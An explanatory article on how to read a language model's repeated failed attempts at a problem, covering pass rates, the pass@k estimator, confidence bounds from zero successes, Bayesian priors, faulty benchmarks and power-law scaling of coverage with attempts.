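# Rarely solved or unsolvable? What failed attempts by a language model show, and when to keep trying

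## What is a pass rate, and in what senses can a problem be unsolvable?

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by producing text, a small piece at a time. A model will usually give different answers if it is asked the same question twice. The answers to an easy question differ mostly in wording, but on a hard one the first answer may be a correct proof and the second a wrong one. A model therefore has a success rate on each problem, which can be zero, 5 percent, or close to 100 percent.

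A low success rate is hard to tell from zero. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will, more often than not, fail ten times in a row, and those failures look the same as those of a model that could never solve it. This matters in mathematics and programming, where a model needs to find a correct answer only once for it to be useful. Models now also work on open problems, research questions that no person has yet solved, where nobody knows beforehand whether success is possible.

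### Why the same question gets different answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model uses that longer text to compute the next probabilities, so a different word near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different result.

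Runs at temperature 0 can differ in practice, although in theory they should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending a model 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. With code that removed this dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change doesn't make the model more accurate. If its one fixed answer is wrong, it will be wrong every time,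 so repeated attempts help only when answers vary.

Small differences between runs can grow when a model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks from real software projects. One task asked for a small addition to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

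### Attempts, verifiers and pass@k

An attempt is one run of a model on a problem, with no memory of earlier runs. Many papers say "sample", "run" or "trial" instead. For an agent, one attempt is the whole session, however many commands it contains. The attempt budget is the limit on tokens, money or time for one attempt, not the number of attempts.

The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. It may be a test suite for a program, a human expert, another model, or a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

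The pass rate, p, is the probability that a given model, in a given setup, solves a given problem in one attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) writes it as an average over the answers the model might give, where each answer scores 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, and each score is weighted by how likely the model is to give that answer. Because the verifier is part of the definition, a faulty one changes the measured pass rate even when the model's answers stay the same.

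If attempts are independent of each other, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what researchers call pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Pass rate p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

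Rarely solved problems are those with pass rates of roughly 0.1 to 10 percent. A few attempts at such a problem will often all fail, but a few hundred or a few thousand will probably include a correct answer.

Papers usually average pass@k over a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Pass@1 is then the ordinary single-attempt score. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "coverage" to mean the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

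Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a twenty-sided die, where rolling one chosen number counts as a pass, has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent. Its chance of passing on each roll is only 5 percent, the same as for the model that succeeds one time in twenty. This is a fair objection to pass@k as a measure of reliability. A company whose agent serves customers cares more about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75 percent success rate, which succeeds in all of three trials only about 42 percent of the time. But pass@k is the natural measure of whether a model can reach an answer at all, provided that somebody can identify the correct attempt.

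### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of attempts

Nobody can look up p for a given problem. An evaluator makes n attempts, counts c successes, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

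Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no success.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and one succeeds. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20, and 11,628 of them, or 75 percent, leave out the successful attempt. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 25 percent.

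A simpler method puts the observed rate, 1 in 20, into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 percent. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average. It amounts to drawing five attempts from the 20 with replacement, so the same attempt can come up more than once, leaving fewer than five different attempts. Their own formula avoids this because any five different attempts out of 20 independent ones are themselves independent.

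The formula requires independent attempts and an n well above k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) finds that an n of two to four times k is enough for a stable benchmark score. When c is zero, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, whether the true pass rate is zero or just small.

### What a benchmark average conceals

Suppose a model scores 5 percent on two benchmarks of 100 problems each. On the first, it always solves the same five problems and never solves the other 95. On the second, it solves each problem one time in twenty. A single attempt per problem yields about five correct answers on either benchmark.

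If the model makes 59 attempts at each problem, coverage stays at 5 percent on the first benchmark but rises to about 95 percent on the second, since 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. A score of 5 percent therefore doesn't show whether more attempts would help.

The total number of successes does not distinguish the two benchmarks. Each has had 5,900 attempts, with 295 successes on the first and about as many on the second. Pooling each benchmark's attempts and applying the estimator once would give a pass@59 of about 95 percent for both, which is badly wrong for the first. Evaluators therefore apply the estimator to each problem separately and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) explains.

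Actual benchmarks fall between the two extremes. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 52.9 percent within five attempts. If it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, its score would have stayed at 34.4 percent after five attempts. If every task had had a pass rate of 34.4 percent, its score would have risen to about 88 percent. So the agent nearly always solved some tasks, nearly always failed others, and had a good number in the middle. Chen and colleagues give three example problems from one benchmark, on which one version of Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. The hardest is to write a function that unscrambles a string whose letters have been rotated in groups of three, and even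 100 attempts would have only a 39 percent chance of producing a correct one.

### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

When a model has failed every attempt at a problem, people tend to call the problem unsolvable for that model. The word covers at least four situations, which require different responses.

A problem may be unsolvable because the question has no answer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models, included a river-crossing puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the original experiments had counted failures on these larger versions against the models. A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) restricted the analysis to fewer than six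 pairs and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Those failures do reveal something about the models, but failures at six pairs reveal nothing, because no model could solve that version in any number of attempts.

A problem can also be out of reach, meaning that it has an answer but the model will not find it in any affordable number of attempts. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability, however small, would solve everything with unlimited attempts. So p is almost never exactly zero, and whether a problem is out of reach depends on the budget. Some setups do produce true zeros. Chen and colleagues used a common form of sampling that discards the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer that needs one of them can never appear. But for someone paying for the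 attempts, a pass rate of one in a billion is no better than zero. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming-contest questions, and none succeeded. They suspect this is because the models were trained on little code.

Other failures come from the setup. The model may lack a tool it needs, a token limit may cut it off, or the verifier may be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that one of their models could not reach full coverage on a set of school arithmetic problems because the answer key had an error. Such faults are common in harder benchmarks too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of them.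 In one, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so correct programs that used another name failed. The audit covered tasks that models often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of all tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement, were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

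A faulty task can have a pass rate above zero. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

Anthropic's rule of thumb for ordinary test tasks is that if a leading model scores zero over 100 trials, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. The company also advises writing a reference solution for each task, which proves that the task's tests can be passed. The rule makes sense for tasks that an engineer designed to be doable, but it applies poorly to open problems, which have no reference solution and may be very hard.

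The remaining possibility is that the model does solve the problem, but rarely. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks that involve operating a computer by typed commands. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once and the much stronger GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. On another, Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Both models used the same tools and verifier, so the 26 successes largely rule out an impossible question or a broken test. The second task may still be beyond the small model, or the small model may solve it only rarely. How well a run of failures can distinguish these two cases is a statistical question.

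### A pass rate belongs to a setup

The comparison between Qwen and GLM also shows that a pass rate depends on the model as well as the problem, since one model rarely solved a task that the other solved almost routinely. It also depends on the temperature and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9 percent in another. When they changed only the temperature for DeepSWE-preview, from 1.0 to 0, its score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

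The best temperature setting can depend on how many attempts the model will get. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, probably because a higher temperature gives more varied answers and only one has to be right. Tuning a model for its first answer may therefore make repeated attempts less useful.

The description should also include the attempt budget and the exact version of the model. A model that needs an hour to find a proof has a pass rate of zero if every attempt stops after ten minutes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies may replace the model behind a product name without announcing it. If that happens, old failures and new attempts under the same name do not measure the same pass rate.

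## How much do a few failed attempts prove?

Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times. The model succeeded once on one task and never on another, but the second task may be rarely solved, like the first, rather than unsolvable. If the model's pass rate on both were 3 percent, 32 attempts would produce no successes 38 percent of the time and exactly one success 37 percent of the time.

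### Failures from a model that can succeed

The table gives the chance that every attempt fails, for four pass rates, if attempts are independent.

| Number of attempts | p = 10% | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 10% | 64% | 96% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 90 | under 0.01% | 1% | 40% | 91% |

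Three failures are very weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that can never solve it will always fail three times in a row, but a model that solves it one time in twenty will also fail three times in a row 86 percent of the time. At that 5 percent pass rate, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. About half of runs succeed by the 14th attempt, while one in ten still has no success after 45. Fifty-nine straight failures would be surprising at a pass rate of 5 percent, but at 1 percent they are more likely than not.

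Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point to one school arithmetic problem in Brown and colleagues' published data. The model Llama-3-70B solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts, a pass rate of 0.13 percent, but solved each of the other 126 problems more than 20 percent of the time. An evaluator who made 64 attempts at the hard problem would have had a 92 percent chance of seeing only failures, and one who made 1,000 attempts would still have had a 27 percent chance.

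A model can also have a low pass rate across a whole set of problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, R1-7B, on multiplying four-digit numbers in base 7. The model scored zero with one attempt per problem but solved 26 percent of the problems within 32 attempts. If all the problems had the same pass rate, that rate would be just under 1 percent.

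### What a run of failures rules out

In practice the evaluator knows the number of failures, n, and wants to know about p. The usual method is to find the pass rate at which n failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper bound. Any higher pass rate would make the observed failures even less likely. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is roughly e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) applied it to medical questions such as how safe an operation is when no patient has yet had a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

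| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 132 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A model that fails four times might still solve the problem more often than not. After 32 failures, Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate on the task it never solved could still be almost 9 percent. So 32 attempts can separate out-of-reach tasks from those with pass rates of 10 percent or more, but not from most rarely solved ones. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models fail to produce on request, drew 20 samples per word at temperature 1. It notes that 20 misses put an upper bound of about 14 percent on the chance of producing the word, and do not prove that the model could never produce it.

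The 95 percent describes the method, not the chance that p lies below a particular bound. If evaluators used the method on many problems, including those with some successes, the true pass rate would exceed the bound at most 5 percent of the time. This guarantee does not hold for problems selected because every attempt failed. Suppose a model has a pass rate of exactly 5 percent on each of 100 problems and makes 59 attempts at each. About five problems will have no successes, and for each of them the bound will be just under 5 percent, which is too low.

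The bound is also a poor estimate of p. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's risk. An estimate of zero would be too confident in the other direction. Winkler and colleagues start from what doctors knew about the old agent and estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022 percent.

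### Why two people can disagree about the same failures

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, the probability someone gives each possibility before seeing the data, and adjusts each probability according to how well that possibility predicts the data.

Take two possibilities for a problem: either the model can never solve it, or p is 5 percent. Ten failures are certain in the first case and have a 60 percent chance in the second. Someone who began with even odds should now give the second possibility a probability of

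(0.5 × 0.599) / (0.5 × 0.599 + 0.5 × 1) = 37 percent

Someone who began by giving it 10 percent should now give it 6 percent. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same ten failures, but one still thinks success is quite possible and the other has almost ruled it out. Their priors may both be reasonable too, since one may have seen a similar model solve the problem and the other may know that specialists have tried for decades.

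Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of "p is 5 percent" by 0.95, so the person who began with even odds would need 43 failures to become as doubtful as the other was at the start. Enough failures would bring their views together, with both considering that possibility very unlikely, but ten are too few.

Even then they would have ruled out only a pass rate of 5 percent. Suppose a third person considers three possibilities equally likely: the problem is impossible, p is 0.1 percent, or p is 5 percent. After 59 failures, the probabilities are 50, 47 and 2 percent. The 5 percent pass rate is now very unlikely, but the chance that the model can solve the problem at all has only fallen from 67 to about 50 percent.

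Nobody has found a neutral prior that settles the disagreement. A uniform prior treats every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and after n failures it gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2), or 8.3 percent for ten failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent and gives 4.5 percent for the same ten failures. Winkler and colleagues find that after 20 failures the Bayesian 95 percent limit can lie anywhere from almost zero to 13.3 percent, depending on which supposedly neutral prior one uses. They add that such priors put half their weight on rates above 50 percent, which makes little sense for an event that everyone expects to be rare. It makes equally little sense for a problem known to be very hard. Both priors also give no weight to a pass rate of exactly zero, so under either one, no run of failures could show that a problem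 is impossible.

The choice of estimate can matter even after many attempts. Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 programming-contest problems out of 140. Singh and Singh calculate that if those 87 have pass rates of zero, 71.3 percent of the 140 problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, on average. With estimates based on the Jeffreys prior, the figure is 67.8 percent.

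### Bayesian alternatives to pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the pass rate. With a uniform prior, c successes in N attempts at a problem give an estimate of (c + 1)/(N + 2). They average these estimates over a benchmark and add a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true average. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

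One study tested 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem, to find how many attempts it takes for the ranking of the models to settle. On problems from the 2025 HMMT contest, the study's method needed about 44 attempts on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. This comparison favours the study's method, because the target ranking was by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, and with a uniform prior the method always ranks models by average accuracy. The method is a good way to compare models' typical performance, but it doesn't show which problems a model can ever solve.

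The prior can also come from earlier results. Hariri and colleagues simulated new versions of models and used the old versions' results as the prior. A few old attempts per problem improved the early rankings, but 16 made the later ones worse because they outweighed the new versions' results. Assuming that a new model will fail wherever its predecessor failed could be the same mistake. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also considers a much weaker prior, taken from a single run at temperature 0.

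In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) obtain a prior from the other problems in the benchmark. They fit a smooth curve, the beta distribution, to the pass rates across all the problems and use it to predict pass@k for more attempts than they made. They concentrate their attempts on the hardest problems, because problems with pass rates of 25 and 75 percent will both almost certainly be solved within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. However, they assume that every pass rate is above zero, so their predictions cannot be evidence that a model could eventually solve everything.

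Singh and Singh show that such predictions depend heavily on the assumed curve. With a fixed number of attempts per problem, very different mixtures of pass rates can produce the same pattern of successes, however many problems are added. For Llama-3-70B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the results from 16 attempts per problem are consistent with anywhere from 0.003 to 7.6 percent remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent. On the school arithmetic problems, the beta curve fitted the 126 easier problems but missed the hard one, predicting that 0.001 percent would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts when the real figure was about 0.2 percent.

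Results on other problems are therefore a limited guide to a particular one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the random variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks. More attempts reduce the uncertainty caused by random variation, but the differences between tasks remain. A model's average score may be a sensible first estimate of its chance of solving a new problem, but a problem it has already failed many times is probably harder than average.

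### How chains of steps produce low pass rates

A fairly capable model can have a pass rate of only 0.1 percent on a problem, so its rare successes need not be pure luck. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a hypothetical case in a note in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. All ten must be right, so the pass rate is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and the model has about an even chance of solving the problem within 709 attempts. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach.

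Small improvements in each step have a large effect on the pass rate:

| Success rate per step | Pass rate for ten steps | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 709 |
| 60% | 0.6% | about 114 |
| 70% | 2.8% | about 24 |
| 80% | 10.7% | about 6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | about 2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 50 to 70 percent makes the pass rate 29 times as high. Checking along the way also helps. If a model that gets each step right half the time could recognise its errors and retry each failed step once, its success rate per step would rise to 75 percent and its pass rate to 5.6 percent. Real problems are less regular, since steps differ in difficulty and there may be several routes to an answer. But the calculation shows how an attempt can be mostly right and still fail, and why the failures of a model that lacks only reliability can look like those of a model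 that lacks an essential idea. If one necessary step has a success rate of zero, the pass rate is zero, however reliable the other nine steps are.

Epoch AI says its own runs cannot distinguish a pass rate of zero from a small one. GPT-5 failed all 132 attempts at each of ten problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. If its pass rate on a problem were 1 in 1,024, it would still fail all 132 attempts 88 percent of the time.

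### What breaks the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same pass rate. A misleading prompt can also make a long run of failures much less informative than it looks. Suppose a problem can be read in two ways and the model nearly always picks the wrong one. Most of a thousand attempts will then answer a different question. These failures show that the pass rate is very low with that wording, but the model might succeed on its first attempt with a clearer one. A pass rate depends on the setup, so a bound calculated for one wording does not apply to another.

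An evaluator who suspects such a problem should expect long streaks of failures more often. Suppose there is an even chance that the prompt misleads every run, making p zero, and that otherwise p is 10 percent. The average pass rate is 5 percent, as in the first table, but the chance of 20 straight failures is 56 percent instead of 36 percent, and the chance of 59 is 50 percent instead of 5 percent. Any uncertainty about p has the same effect, because early failures make a low pass rate more likely, which makes further failures more likely.

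Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, describe this effect as a smaller "effective number" of attempts:

effective attempts ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With ρ at 0.1, 100 attempts count as about nine independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than ten. Shah and colleagues call the formula crude. In the misleading-prompt example, ρ is about 0.053, so 20 attempts count as ten, and the formula predicts a 60 percent chance that all fail, close to the true 56 percent. For very large numbers of attempts it predicts 38 percent, although the true chance never falls below 50 percent. The formula is a useful warning against counting every attempt as independent, but it can still understate the chance that all of them fail.

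Training can make a model's attempts more alike. Shah and colleagues describe a model that assigns 70 percent probability to answering "yes" to a question and 30 percent to "no". Training that rewards only single-attempt accuracy pushes the model towards always answering "yes". If the right answer is "no", its pass rate falls from 30 percent to zero, and further attempts repeat the error. They propose training a model to use a different approach for each strategy number in the prompt. On school arithmetic problems, this raised pass@k by about 3 percent for two models but made a third worse.

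A simpler response is to change the prompt between attempts. But when a model succeeds after a hint, the hint may not be the reason, because more attempts with the original prompt might also have succeeded. *Knowing Without Naming* therefore includes a comparison in which the model gets 20 more samples with the original prompt.

Attempts are also not independent when a model sees its earlier failures. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its mistakes or repairs a program after reading the error messages. Such a model may do better on each try, or it may keep trying the same bad idea. The formulas require independent attempts, so they don't apply to rounds of revision in either case.

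### What one success settles

If p is zero, no attempt can succeed, so one real solution proves that the model can solve the problem in that setup, whether it comes on the second attempt or the ten-thousandth. A lucky guess doesn't count, and twenty guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost certainly include the right answer. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

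Failures can only lower the upper bound on p, and the bound never reaches zero. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) concludes that repeated attempts at a benchmark give a lower limit on the share of problems a model can ever solve, but no useful upper limit. Llama-3-70B solved 53 of the 140 programming-contest problems at least once in 10,000 attempts at each, so it can solve at least those 53, but the data are still compatible with it being able to solve all 140.

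Proving a problem impossible takes a different kind of argument, such as the proof that some versions of the river-crossing puzzle have no solution. Failures can show that the pass rate is below some chosen level, and Ye suggests basing that level on the largest number of attempts anyone would make. A model has to fail 299 times in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its pass rate is below 1 percent, and 2,995 times in a row to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

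## What happens when a model is run many times on the same hard problems?

Ruling out a pass rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 straight failures, and few evaluators make that many attempts. In 2024, developers usually gave a model one attempt at each problem. For *Large Language Monkeys*, published that year, Brown and colleagues gave several models as many as 10,000 attempts at each problem to find out how coverage grows with the number of attempts.

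### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The experiments used five sets of problems. The first two were 128 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 128 harder competition problems from MATH, all with short final answers. The third had 130 MATH problems restated in Lean, and the fourth had 140 programming-contest questions from CodeContests. The fifth was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues from real software projects that a model must fix by editing the code. Models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets and 250 at each issue in SWE-bench Lite.

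The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56 percent at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43 percent. Some much weaker models gained even more in relative terms:

| Model and problems | Coverage, 1 attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
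|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The last row needs some caution because Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards and MATH attempts were graded only on the final answer. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so 10,000 attempts probably include many lucky guesses. A working program is much harder to guess, so the SWE-bench Lite result is better evidence that repeated attempts can uncover real solutions.

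Running a cheap model several times could also cost less than running an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. When Brown and colleagues instead held the amount of computation fixed, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

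They also compared models from the same family. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves had similar shapes, with the weaker models' curves further to the right. So a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. If it needs ten times as many to reach 20 percent, it will need about ten times as many to reach 40 percent.

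For most models and problem sets, a simple formula described the whole curve fairly well:

log(coverage) ≈ −a × k^(−b)

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is close to 100 percent, the negative of its logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share is roughly a × k^(−b). This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the unsolved share by the same number. The formula fitted the Lean problems poorly.

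### Why the average improves more slowly than each problem

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law seems to conflict with the arithmetic for a single problem, where the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. One might expect the average across problems to fall exponentially too.

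They checked this on the Pythia models' results on the 128 MATH problems. The chance of continued failure did fall exponentially on each problem, while the average over all the problems followed a power law. This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easier ones within a few attempts, and those that remain are harder on average. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have pass rates below about 1/k, so how quickly the average falls depends on how many problems have such low pass rates.

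The exact relation takes only a few lines of calculus. Let f(p) be the density of pass rates, meaning that f(p) is large where many problems have a pass rate near p. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is almost zero unless p is very small, so only the density near zero matters. Suppose that there it behaves like a power of p:

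f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1), with b greater than 0

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Extending the integral to infinity then adds almost nothing, so

U(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp, for p from 0 to infinity

Now replace p by x/k. The factor p^(b−1) becomes x^(b−1) × k^(1−b), and dp becomes dx/k. Together they give a factor of k^(−b), which can move outside the integral:

U(k) ≈ C × k^(−b) ∫ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

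The remaining integral is the gamma function of b, which doesn't depend on k. So if the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls like k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the density near zero must have this form if the unsolved share follows this power law for large k.

The exponent b measures how scarce the very hard problems are. If b is 1, the density near zero is flat. If b is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, and a large share of the problems have tiny pass rates. The table compares one problem with a pass rate of 5 percent with two imaginary benchmarks. In the first, every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally common. In the second, the density is 0.3 × p^(−0.7), so b is 0.3 and about 13 percent of the problems have pass rates below 0.1 percent.

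| Attempts | Chance that one problem at 5% is unsolved | Share unsolved, b = 1 | Share unsolved, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 9.1% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 5.7% |

On the second benchmark, once the model has made enough attempts, making ten times as many cuts the share of unsolved problems by half at most. Every problem can still be solved in principle, because the model's pass rate on each one is above zero.

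A real benchmark has a limited number of problems, so its pass rates can't have a smooth density all the way down to zero. If every problem is solvable, the model will eventually have only the hardest one left, and from then on the chance of failure falls exponentially with more attempts. A power law can therefore describe a benchmark only over some range of attempts. If the hardest problem had a pass rate of 5 percent, the slow power-law decline would never appear.

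Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why so many benchmarks have the right mixture of difficulties. One is that benchmark designers try to include a range of difficulties, and the other is that researchers are more likely to pay attention to a pattern as neat as a power law. If either is right, the exponent is specific to a particular model on a particular collection of problems, and there is little reason to expect the same exponent elsewhere.

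Some problems may also have a pass rate of exactly zero. If their share is z, and the rest follow the power law, the formula becomes

U(k) ≈ z + (1 − z) × C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

More attempts reduce the second term but leave z unchanged. Coverage then approaches a ceiling of 1 − z instead of 100 percent.

### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems in four groups. The model has a pass rate of 50 percent on each of 40 problems, 5 percent on each of 30, and 0.1 percent on each of 20. It can never solve the other 10. The table gives the expected number of problems with at least one success.

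| Attempts at each problem | 40 problems at 50% | 30 problems at 5% | 20 problems at 0.1% | 10 problems at 0% | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 52.2 |
| 32 | 40.0 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 64.8 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 71.7 |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 12.6 | 0 | 82.6 |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 90.0 |

Coverage triples between the first attempt and the 32nd, then takes another 968 attempts to rise by 18 points. It can never exceed 90.

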